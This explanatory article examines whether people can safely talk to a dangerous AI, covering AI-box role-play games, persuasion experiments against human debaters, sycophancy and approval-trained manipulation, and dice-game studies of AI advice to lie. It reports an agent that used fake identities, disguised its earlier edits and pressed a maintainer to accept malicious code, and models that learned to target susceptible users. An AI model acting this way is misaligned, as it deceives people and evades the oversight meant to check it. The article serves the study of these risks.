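# Whether a person can safely talk to a dangerous AI, and how the conversation can change the person

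## The question and its terms

An artificial intelligence with no body, no internet connection and no control over other machines can still affect the world if someone reads what it writes. What people read can lead them to make decisions, change their minds and sometimes see their own lives differently. Philosophers and computer scientists first asked whether a person could safely exchange messages with a dangerous AI when they were imagining machines far cleverer than any human. Psychologists now ask the same question about products that hundreds of millions of people use every week.

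A *channel* is the means by which a person and an AI exchange messages, such as a text window. A *dangerous AI* is one whose outputs may harm the person who receives them, either because its goals are opposed to theirs or because it is flawed. A *misaligned* AI pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not want, and it can do so without being hostile to the person talking to it.

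The forum post *Oracle AGI* describes the simplest version of the situation. An AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level) runs on a physically isolated computer and may be misaligned. A few selected people talk to it through a perfectly secure text channel, its only connection to the outside. One of them might be a doctor who wants a drug design, or an engineer who has to judge whether the system is fit for release. The doctor is using the AI as an *oracle*, an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. The engineer is an *overseer*, a person whose judgements serve to train, check or direct an AI. Overseers cannot avoid the AI, because their job is to read its output.

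### Why nobody can seal the channel

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered the obvious remedy, which is to build the AI inside a simulated world, watch how it behaves there, and give it access to the real world only if it turns out to be benign. He called the perfect version a "leakproof singularity" (the singularity being a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence) and judged it "impossible, or at least pointless". He argued that an AI must have some effect on people to be useful or even interesting to them. They must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out.

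Chalmers also worried about information leaking in. An AI that knows about people can work out how to influence them, so a leakproof design would have to block information in both directions. He advised against talking to such systems directly or giving them access to information about humans, and he wanted their simulated worlds to have as few design quirks as possible, since a clever enough system might use those quirks to draw inferences about its makers. Today's chatbots already have the information about humans that he wanted to withhold, because their developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing.

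How much follows from this depends on what one assumes about persuasion. It is close to a matter of logic that information escapes from any useful AI. Chalmers made the further claim that this information is enough to get the AI released, but with confidence only about systems far beyond human intelligence, which he expected to reverse-engineer human psychology. That amounts to assuming *superpersuasion*, an ability to change people's minds well beyond that of the best human persuaders. For earlier and weaker systems, he thought confinement was imperfect but worth having. He was also concerned with one outcome, somebody letting the AI out, but a person might refuse to release it and still be changed by the conversation.

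*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) responds to the same worry with rules that tighten as the AI becomes more intelligent. Past some level of intelligence, an untrusted AGI should hold no "bidirectional conversations" with people, and above a still higher level, people should treat even its log files with great care. The paper bases this partly on a 2002 role-play in which one person played a confined AI and another played the *gatekeeper*, who talks to the AI and alone decides whether to release it. Instead of cutting off communication entirely, people can limit the AI to a channel with less *bandwidth*, which is the amount of information an answer can carry, measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, while a page of prose carries thousands. Limiting bandwidth helps only if someone has considered what the AI could still send. The 2016 paper notes that an AI limited to producing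 images might hide messages in them, and *Oracle AGI* describes a hypothetical case in which a reader shares helpful-looking text with the public, unaware that it contains hidden instructions for somebody else.

The AI can also learn about the person from what they type. A question shows what the person wants and does not know, and their response to an answer shows whether it worked. One reply to *Oracle AGI* observes that "select humans" implies continued contact, which would give the AI time to study each person's weaknesses. *Bidirectional influence* is the resulting loop, in which the person's messages change what the AI says next and the AI's messages change what the person thinks and says next.

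### How a chatbot builds its reply

Half of that loop is built into present-day chatbots. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares the way a chatbot answers to completing a torn film script. The script shows what a person asked an AI assistant, but the assistant's answer is missing. A machine that can predict the next word of any text could fill in the answer one word at a time.

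Thomas (2025) describes the steps in *What AI chatbots are actually doing under the hood*. The software puts the user's question into a transcript and feeds it to a language model. The model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The software picks one with some randomness, usually from the likelier candidates, then adds it to the transcript and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The model retains nothing between predictions, so when the user answers, the software feeds in the whole transcript again, and anything the chatbot seems to recall about the conversation has to be in the text it receives.

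Each of a chatbot's replies depends on everything the user and the model have already written. If the chatbot agrees in its third message that a colleague's behaviour looks suspicious, that agreement is part of the input for its thirtieth. Training counters this influence by encouraging a steady, helpful manner, but only to a limited extent. A model's *persona* is the character it presents in a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes one account in which the helpful assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. That account would help explain why the character can shift as the conversation goes on.

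Researchers have measured such shifts inside the models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to how assistant-like the model is being. When one AI model played the user and another the assistant, the assistant stayed close to its usual persona in conversations about coding and writing. It drifted furthest, without being tricked, when the simulated user was working through emotional trouble or pressing it on AI self-awareness. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found that some did drift in very long coding sessions. Compressing the earlier conversation into a shorter version did not reliably bring them back, but a single corrective reminder largely did. Neither study can show what happens to a human in such a conversation, because both measured the model.

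### Four things a conversation can change

Armstrong (2017), in *Hacking humans*, distinguishes three things people might mean when they say an AI has "hacked" someone: it got them to do one specific thing, changed their values, or overwhelmed their independence altogether. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, use different categories: inaccurate beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not authentically the person's own, and actions at odds with the person's values. Together, these lists suggest four targets: one decision, a factual belief, a value or standard of conduct, and the ability to tell what is real.

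*Corruption* of a person is a change in their conduct, beliefs or values that they would have rejected beforehand and that outlasts the message that caused it. Education is a difficult case for this definition, because a student may leave university with convictions that would have appalled her at eighteen. The definition can still exclude education, because people can accept or reject the way they are changed as well as the result. The student could reasonably have enrolled even if she had been told that years of reading and argument might alter her views, but she would probably have declined if told that a machine would search for whichever sentences changed them.

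Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, make much the same distinction. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person room to reflect on them, while manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason. They count manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, and any bad result as a second harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that rational persuasion leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse, but acknowledges that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence in practice.

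Armstrong proposes a test that does not require examining anyone's thoughts. If an AI, under given conditions, could convince any human of any belief, then those conditions do not restrain it and the process is unlikely to track the truth. Passing the test proves little, since an AI that can instil only some falsehoods is still a problem. Commenters objected that charismatic humans already do all this. Armstrong replied that people judge methods of persuasion partly by how strongly they work, so they accept a quiet chat but consider weeks of sleep deprivation brainwashing, and that an AI might achieve the effects of brainwashing through a quiet chat alone.

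A person can make **one decision** under an AI's influence without being corrupted. A gatekeeper who lets an AI out and regrets it the next morning may have exactly the same values as the day before, but the AI has still been released. The person's conduct has changed in a lasting way only if they would do the same again later, after the conversation has ended. Someone persuaded by a good argument would also do it again, and could explain why. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's opinions can change without a matching change in their decisions. Their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India either talked to a Google model that was promoting one option or read slanted information cards. On food supplements, the model reversed more people's preferences than the cards did when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, but willingness to pay for a trial did not differ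 significantly. On investments, people who had talked to the model were more willing to stake their bonus money. The researchers took these measurements in the same session, so the results cannot show whether any change lasted.

Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might leave that person believing that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. The change in this factual belief is lasting if the person still holds it some weeks later and acts on it. If they had formed the belief in the ordinary way, a species survey that contradicted it would make them doubt it.

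**A value or standard of conduct.** The same person might know every fact about the forest and still come to believe, under pressure they did not notice, that economic need overrides environmental protection. Sharma and colleagues define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, so a lasting change should also appear in new cases, such as a river or a different forest, when the person is not talking to the AI. A sound argument can also change a person's values. It differs from unnoticed pressure in whether the person would still stand by the new principle after seeing how they came to hold it, which can rarely be determined from a chat log.

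**The ability to tell what is real.** Damage to this ability is more serious than any single false belief, because a person needs it to discover the error. *Delusional spiralling* is growing confidence in a false and outlandish belief over a long exchange with a chatbot. In some of the worst conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, users treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of surveillance, the chatbot confirmed it, and the users built explanations that no evidence could count against. Someone who has only learned something surprising can still say what would change their mind. The damage has lasted if the person still treats new events as proof of the belief after the conversation ends.

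### Where the danger comes from

An AI may intend to change the person it talks to. Intention in this sense need not imply a human-like mind. Under the definition that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adopts, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Testers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that an AI agent had used fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Their paper leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, in a caveat quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

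Other systems become manipulative because their training rewards approval. Developers commonly adjust chatbots using human ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This can produce *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate its user regardless of the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues more generally that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, since its rewards tend to depend on what people do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Simulated users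 may be easier to fool than real ones, but Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real approval ratings. Conversations with at least moderate potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions earned a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

A chatbot can also do harm by repeating and strengthening what the user brings. Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots distorted users' view of reality more often by validating what they already believed than by inventing falsehoods, and that in most of the patterns they identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Approval training may well produce this behavior, so the two causes overlap. An AI that intends to change the user differs more in practice, because it might look for a way around a precaution, which a chatbot that echoes its user will not do. Harm from flawed systems is good evidence that text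 alone can change people, but it gives little reason to think that a safeguard that works against an echoing chatbot would hold against an AI trying to defeat it.

### Two meanings of "transmitting corruption"

The phrase literally means that the person adopts the AI's aims or standards, as a recruit might adopt the outlook of a movement. It can also be used loosely to mean that the AI's faults harm or mislead the person, whose own values may not change. For example, a person might come to believe, after talking to a chatbot, that the neighbours are spying on them, without adopting any of the chatbot's goals.

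Evidence for the loose sense comes from ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had taken on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that the chatbot wrote for them and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me". Both rates are small, but the number of conversations is enormous, and the researchers think the rates are probably underestimates. They detected no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, but their method may have missed such cases because it looked for signs such as regret, which a person whose standards had changed might not feel.

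The evidence for the literal sense comes from experiments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss moral scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. The participants' ratings moved in the intended direction and had not moved back two weeks later. The study was small, its participants were mostly young adults, and it tested judgements of the same scenarios, not new ones. The researchers chose which way the chatbot would push, so the experiment does not show whether an AI would pass on aims of its own.

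## The AI-box experiment and later tests of persuasion through text

In the earliest test of whether an AI could persuade a person to let it out, a human played the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had repeatedly argued with people who suggested keeping a powerful AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. He answered that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, with a mind beyond the human range, would persuade someone to release it.

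*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents the argument as a dialogue written for an internet mailing list. One speaker does not see how talk alone could make him release an AI that he wanted to keep confined. The other says the AI would make him want to release it, because a mind that thinks faster and better than a human can probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The doubter replies that he can always say no. Neither has any evidence yet, so the second speaker offers to play the AI himself.

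### The rules and the first two games

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI and Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper. They agreed to talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and Russell could decide beforehand to believe anything, as firmly as he liked. If he kept the AI in its box, Yudkowsky would pay him $10. In July David McFadzean played the gatekeeper, with $20 at stake. Both men released the AI. The players had agreed to keep their conversations secret, so only the outcomes are public.

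These games had few rules beyond the two hours and the secrecy, but Yudkowsky later published a fuller protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment. The person playing the AI may promise anything within the story but may not offer the gatekeeper real-world inducements such as money. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the minimum time is up, and cannot end the discussion by demanding something a human player cannot supply. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI's player can claim to have provided one, and both players then treat the cure as real.

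Another subscriber to the list objected that the AI's player might lie, even about accepting the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper had the final say on whether anyone had broken the rules, because the AI was not out until the gatekeeper sent a message saying so.

Another subscriber asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky refused because he did not want people to read a transcript and decide that they would never have fallen for it. He thought that people who did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to convince themselves that they were safe. He added that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives complete control of a computer.

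### Three wins in five

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. He played three more gatekeepers after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of these games and lost the next two, which left him with three wins in five. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started losing.

The later gatekeepers differed from the first two in attitude as well as in the size of the stake. Russell and McFadzean had argued the doubter's side, while the later players struck Yudkowsky as merely curious. The later gatekeeper who released him has since said that he had set out to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see how the AI's side would play. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a serious reason outside the game to win. Yudkowsky's two losses are consistent with that view but too few to establish it.

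Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player who had lost an earlier game as the AI reported winning two later ones. Nobody has a complete count of these games, and players who win as the AI have more reason to write about it than those who lose, so the published results probably overstate how often gatekeepers give in.

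### What the releases are evidence of

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five games would be consistent with any true success rate between about 15% and 95% (the 95% confidence interval). In fact, every gatekeeper had volunteered, and all but the first knew that Yudkowsky had won before.

Because the conversation is secret, outsiders cannot judge how hard the gatekeeper tried. In 2002, a subscriber who signed himself Hal noticed this problem and proposed a remedy that would have kept the conversation private. Before the game, outsiders would publicly question the gatekeeper about why he wanted to keep the AI in, and suggest further reasons for doing so. If he then released it, readers could at least see how firm his conviction had been.

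A harsher critic argued in *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011) that the game shows only that Yudkowsky can get somebody to post a message saying they let the AI out. The critic reasoned that a human player could threaten the gatekeeper's family in real life, which a boxed AI could not do, and that anyone would rather lose a few dollars than run that risk. Commenters pointed out that the protocol forbids such threats and that Yudkowsky has denied bribing anyone or otherwise violating the spirit of the experiment. The critic answered that he could not know what had happened without seeing the chat. Another commenter observed that a chat log could also be faked, so only watching a game would satisfy someone suspicious enough. Collusion seems unlikely, though, because Yudkowsky went on to play for large sums and lost twice.

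The game also differs from real confinement in ways that make the gatekeeper's job harder and in ways that make it easier. A real gatekeeper would have much more to lose than $20, and could go home, sleep on the decision and ask a colleague, which a player who has promised to stay for a two-hour conversation can't do. Anders Sandberg proposed a richer scenario, to give the players a stronger motive for keeping the AI in, and a committee of gatekeepers instead of one. Yudkowsky discussed running the game as a role-play in reply. But a real gatekeeper might also face the AI every working day for years, and might have real incentives to release it as well as to hold it. The "AI" in all of these games was an ordinary person who could only type, and some of these players still won, which is some evidence about what a more capable mind could do.

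If the players' accounts are true, the games show that a person who feels certain he would say no may be wrong. That refutes the doubter's original claim to be certain. But the games tested only one decision. Nobody recorded what the gatekeepers believed beforehand about confining AI, or asked them again a month later, so the games cannot show whether anyone was changed for longer than the conversation lasted.

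### AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Later experiments put real AI systems in Yudkowsky's role and measured how much they persuaded people. The early results conflicted. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers some studies in which models were at least as persuasive as human writers and others in which they were less persuasive, and it attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. Few of those studies compared a model with people who were skilled at persuasion and had a reason to try.

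*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion through text, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them. The researchers did not tell them which it was. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so that the researchers could subtract any change that came from taking part.

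The human persuaders ranged from random members of an online survey panel to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance for pay and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table gives the average shift each group produced beyond the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

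| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

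The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any moment. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

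Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write them, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also nearly unable to tell when they were hearing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had made things up. These results suggest that a dangerous AI could mislead people without being more eloquent than they are, as long as it can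 produce plausible claims faster than they can check them.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children competed with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to get participants to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants gave real money, but the amounts were very small, and few of them would later regret supporting the cause.

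In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their policy views, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after about four and a half months. Most of the effect of these conversations was therefore temporary, but a small part lasted, which is roughly what one would expect from a single short talk with a stranger about public policy. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or add to it, which matters for someone who consults the same system every day.

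Unlike a gatekeeper, these participants had no particular reason to resist. They had not decided in advance to hold their position, nobody had warned them that the other party might be dangerous, and they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The AI systems were following a researcher's instruction to persuade by giving information. The experiments therefore show how well current systems persuade people who are not trying to resist, and provide much less evidence about people who are prepared to.

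### When the persuader is sometimes wrong on purpose

An earlier contest comes closer to that situation, because its participants knew that their adviser might mislead them and lost money if they followed bad advice. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most quiz takers chatted about every question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that the partner could be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

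Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The gap was widest when the persuader argued for the wrong answer, which people then chose on 45.7% of questions with Claude and 35.4% with humans. People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. Misleading advice from Claude lowered scores to 55.1%, while honest advice raised them to 82.4%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not beat the human persuaders overall but was again better at deceiving. That comparison is weaker because it reused the human persuaders from the first study instead of a new random assignment.

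Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to roughly four by the tenth question. The humans did not become less persuasive as the quiz went on. Liu and colleagues found Claude's decline almost entirely in the questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, their rate of agreement with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

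This is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that people can learn within minutes to discount an AI that has tried to fool them. But the participants learned this because they could answer some of the questions themselves, whereas a doctor who has asked an oracle for a new drug has nothing to compare its answer with. The random mixture of honest and dishonest advice also exposed the model early. An AI that chose when to mislead its reader could give good answers for months and then mislead them once, on the question that mattered, and the experiment gives no reason to think the reader would be on guard by then.

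The two studies give different explanations for why the models won. Liu and colleagues tied Claude's success to its use of words that express total conviction, such as "completely" and "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer such words than the humans did, and that this had no effect on the AI's lead. The studies used different models and tasks, and both explanations rest largely on correlations. The experiment that slowed the AI down is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect went away.

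### An attempt on a real maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer who, unlike these participants, had not signed up for a study. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which the institute left several models connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

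The maintainer's case was the most serious. The agent tried to complete the challenge by getting a malicious change accepted into publicly used software, and it researched the people who maintained the project. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who also suspected it examined it in an isolated environment built for handling dangerous software.

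Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at a difficult task, made worse in some runs by faulty instructions that led the agent to conclude there was no legitimate solution. The agent sought the maintainer's approval only as a means to an end, as Yudkowsky's imagined AI would with its gatekeeper. This case is therefore the closest one here to an AI that intends to change what a person does. The account comes mostly from AISI itself. Scientific American reported the same events, but AISI declined its interview requests.

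One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often such attempts would work, but the circumstances help to explain it. The maintainer could inspect the code instead of trusting its supposed author's description, other people were watching, and the maintainer was free to stop talking at any time. A gatekeeper in the box experiment has none of these advantages. Even so, AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

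### The dispute over superpersuasion

Yudkowsky's original claim was about minds far above the human level, so no experiment with current systems can settle it. He argues that people who cannot think of anything that would change their minds have learned only that their own search found nothing, and that a better search might succeed. A commenter on *About the AI-Box experiment* inferred from the games that if Yudkowsky can win them, anything smarter than him can too.

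The critic who wrote that post answered with an analogy. Humans are far more intelligent than cats, yet no human can take over a cat's mind, least of all by exchanging messages through a terminal that a cat can use. Superior intelligence does not automatically bring control, because the weaker mind may give the stronger one no way to influence it. One weakness of the analogy is that cats are hard to persuade largely because they do not understand language, whereas people change their plans every day because of something they have read. But it does show that the claim depends on a premise about human minds as well as one about artificial minds. It assumes that some words would work on a given person who is determined to resist. The box games support that premise for some people but do not settle whether it holds for everyone else.

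The measured effects are less dramatic than a takeover. In the first two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems shifted participants' views by an average of 13.9 points, about 40% more than the 9.9 points achieved by the best individual debater. It is debatable whether that is "well beyond" the best human persuaders. Among participants who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans, so AI still failed to persuade about half of them. The difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the number of factual claims, which suggests that the AI systems were more persuasive mainly because they could supply more information faster.

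Making claims faster may not make AI systems much more persuasive. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with a gain of about four points, and the relationship that the researchers fitted is logarithmic. If it held, another four points would require more than a hundred claims in a fifteen-minute conversation, which is more than anyone could take in. A future system might find another route to persuasion. The experiments on attitudes showed no sign of one, but they tested only one strategy and were not designed to find others.

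A dangerous AI also may not need superpersuasion. Rare failures matter for security because one release is enough. Even a weak persuader, with a 1% chance of getting the gatekeeper to give in during each conversation, would have about a 63% chance of at least one release over a hundred conversations, if the chances were independent. The agent in the AISI incident showed that a refusal is only a small setback for a system that can return under a new name. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues note that in mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how convincing it is. They add that identity checks and people's limited attention may keep even a very persuasive system from reaching its targets.

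The gatekeeper who lost to Yudkowsky in the third game does not think the games show confinement to be useless. He still favours confining advanced systems, because it takes few resources and would help most with AI only modestly more capable than people. A committee, as Sandberg suggested, should be harder to persuade than a lone gatekeeper. If release required two people to agree, and each had an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance per attempt would fall to one in ten thousand. But the two chances may not be independent, since an argument good enough to persuade one careful person has a fair chance of persuading the next.

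## Experiments on whether bad advice changes conduct and moral judgement

Nobody asked participants in the persuasion contests on political and charitable questions to do anything they considered wrong. A person can change their mind about a policy after talking to an AI without becoming less honest. To test whether bad conduct can pass from an AI to a person, researchers have given people advice to lie and a financial reason to follow it.

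### A dice game in which lying pays

In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) tested 1,572 people with a two-player dice game. The first player rolls a die in private and reports the number. The second player sees that report, then also rolls a die in private and reports a number. If the reports match, each player earns 50 cents for a pair of ones, a dollar for a pair of twos, and so on up to three dollars for a pair of sixes. If they differ, neither earns anything.

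Two honest players match one time in six and earn about 29 cents each on average, while two players who both claim a six earn three dollars each. The first player can report a six instead of a two without penalty, which triples the prize if the second player matches it. Nobody else sees the die, so the researchers could not tell whether any particular player had lied. They could detect lying in a group by comparing its average report with 3.5, the average expected from honest reports.

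Before reporting, most first players read a piece of advice that was either written by a person or generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A control group read none. The researchers had 395 other people write the human advice. Some of these writers could earn three dollars if the reader reported honestly, and the rest if the reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-2 separately on the honest and the dishonest advice so that it could generate new advice of either kind.

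*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the same team later repeated the experiment with 1,817 people and a larger model, GPT-J. This time each person played alone and earned more for reporting a higher number, so nobody could excuse a lie as a favour to a partner. The table gives the average reports of people who did not know for certain whether a human or an AI had written their advice.

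| Advice | Average report, 2021 (GPT-2) | Average report, 2023 (GPT-J) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 3.98 |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| AI advice to lie | 4.99 | 4.59 |

People exaggerated somewhat even without advice. In the first experiment, AI advice to lie roughly doubled the exaggeration, from 0.72 above the honest average to 1.49. Human advice to lie had about the same effect in both experiments. In the second, the average was 4.58 with human advice and 4.59 with AI advice. Participants who tried to guess whether a person or an AI had written their advice did no better than chance.

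The share of sixes better indicates how many people followed the advice exactly. In the second experiment, 20.7% of people without advice reported a six, compared with 32.4% of those who had read AI advice to lie. Honest reporting would produce 16.7%. If everyone who rolled a six reported it, then about one in twenty of the others falsely claimed a six without advice, and about one in five did so after reading it. The advice clearly had an effect, but most people who could have profited from falsely claiming a six still did not.

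Advice to be honest made no difference, whoever wrote it. Advice to lie may work because it gives people an excuse for something they were already tempted to do, whereas advice to be honest asks them to give up money. This explanation is more likely than simple persuasion, which one would expect to work in both directions. Participants' ratings fit this account. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had read advice to lie rated exaggerating the roll as more justifiable than people who had read advice to be honest did (41 against 28), and as more common (76 against 67). However, they gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so some may have been justifying a lie they had already told.

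Leib and colleagues also suggested that an AI adviser can serve as a scapegoat. The second experiment gives this idea less support. Participants generally held themselves more responsible than the human or AI adviser, and how justifiable they found the lie predicted what they reported, while how they divided responsibility did not.

### What disclosure left out

Governments often propose telling people when they are dealing with an AI. Both experiments tested this by telling some participants who or what had written their advice, and neither found that it weakened the effect. In the second experiment, people who knew that an AI had written the advice to lie reported an average of 4.61, compared with 4.59 for those who did not know.

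This result is limited in three ways. The participants in the comparison group knew that there was a 50% chance that an AI had written their advice. In the second experiment, those who learned the source also read that the AI had been trained on advice from other participants, so they might have treated its output as a summary of what people like them thought. And the human advisers were not allowed to mention that they stood to gain from what the reader reported. Participants who learned who wrote the advice did not learn why it recommended lying. With a dangerous AI, knowing why would matter more, although a mathematical model of an informed user, discussed later, gives reason to doubt that even this would be enough to protect the user.

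Both experiments used models that are very weak by today's standards. In the second, the researchers partly made up for this by having two people check a sample of the texts for coherence and clarity, and by showing participants only texts that passed. Each participant read one short text and could not reply to it. A current chatbot could answer a reader's doubts, which would probably make bad advice more effective, but it might also refuse to recommend lying.

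No published study seems to have repeated the dice game with a current model. The closest follow-up, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), used GPT-4 to write advice for people choosing between a selfish and a prosocial option in an investment task. The task involved selfishness rather than dishonesty, and the study mainly examined whether advice reduces the punishment that selfish people receive.

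The dice games offer partial evidence that an AI can "transmit corruption" in the literal sense. People behaved worse after reading what the machine wrote, but the machine had no standards of its own to pass on. It imitated human writers, half of whom had a financial reason to recommend lying. The researchers also recorded only one report from each person and did not test whether anyone was less honest the next day. A dangerous AI could use the same weakness to get readers to do something they are already tempted to do. The experiments give less reason to think it could influence a reader who has nothing to gain.

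### Advisers, delegates and other roles

Advising is one of four roles in which an AI might make someone behave worse. The AI can be a *role model*, as when human traders copy the manipulative strategies of trading software, or an *adviser*, as in the dice games. As a *partner*, it takes part in the wrongdoing and shares the blame, as when a student and a text generator produce a fraudulent essay together. As a *delegate*, it does the wrong thing on someone's behalf. A shopkeeper might tell pricing software to maximise profit, for example, and never ask whether it is colluding with competitors.

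A role model or an adviser may change what a person considers acceptable. A partner or a delegate can make it easier for the person to act against their standards without changing them, because the person does less of the wrongdoing themselves and can claim not to have known about it. In 2021 it was reasonable to think that AI was no more corrupting than a human adviser and might be more dangerous as a delegate. The persuasion contests since then cast some doubt on the claim about advisers, though they did not test advice to do wrong. Newer experiments support the claim about delegates.

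Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 experiments on delegation. In the first of their main studies, 597 people had ten die rolls to report and earned one cent for a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The others had to give the job to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

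- About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules, such as which number the machine should report after a three.
- About 50% were honest when they chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from.
- About 15% were honest when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

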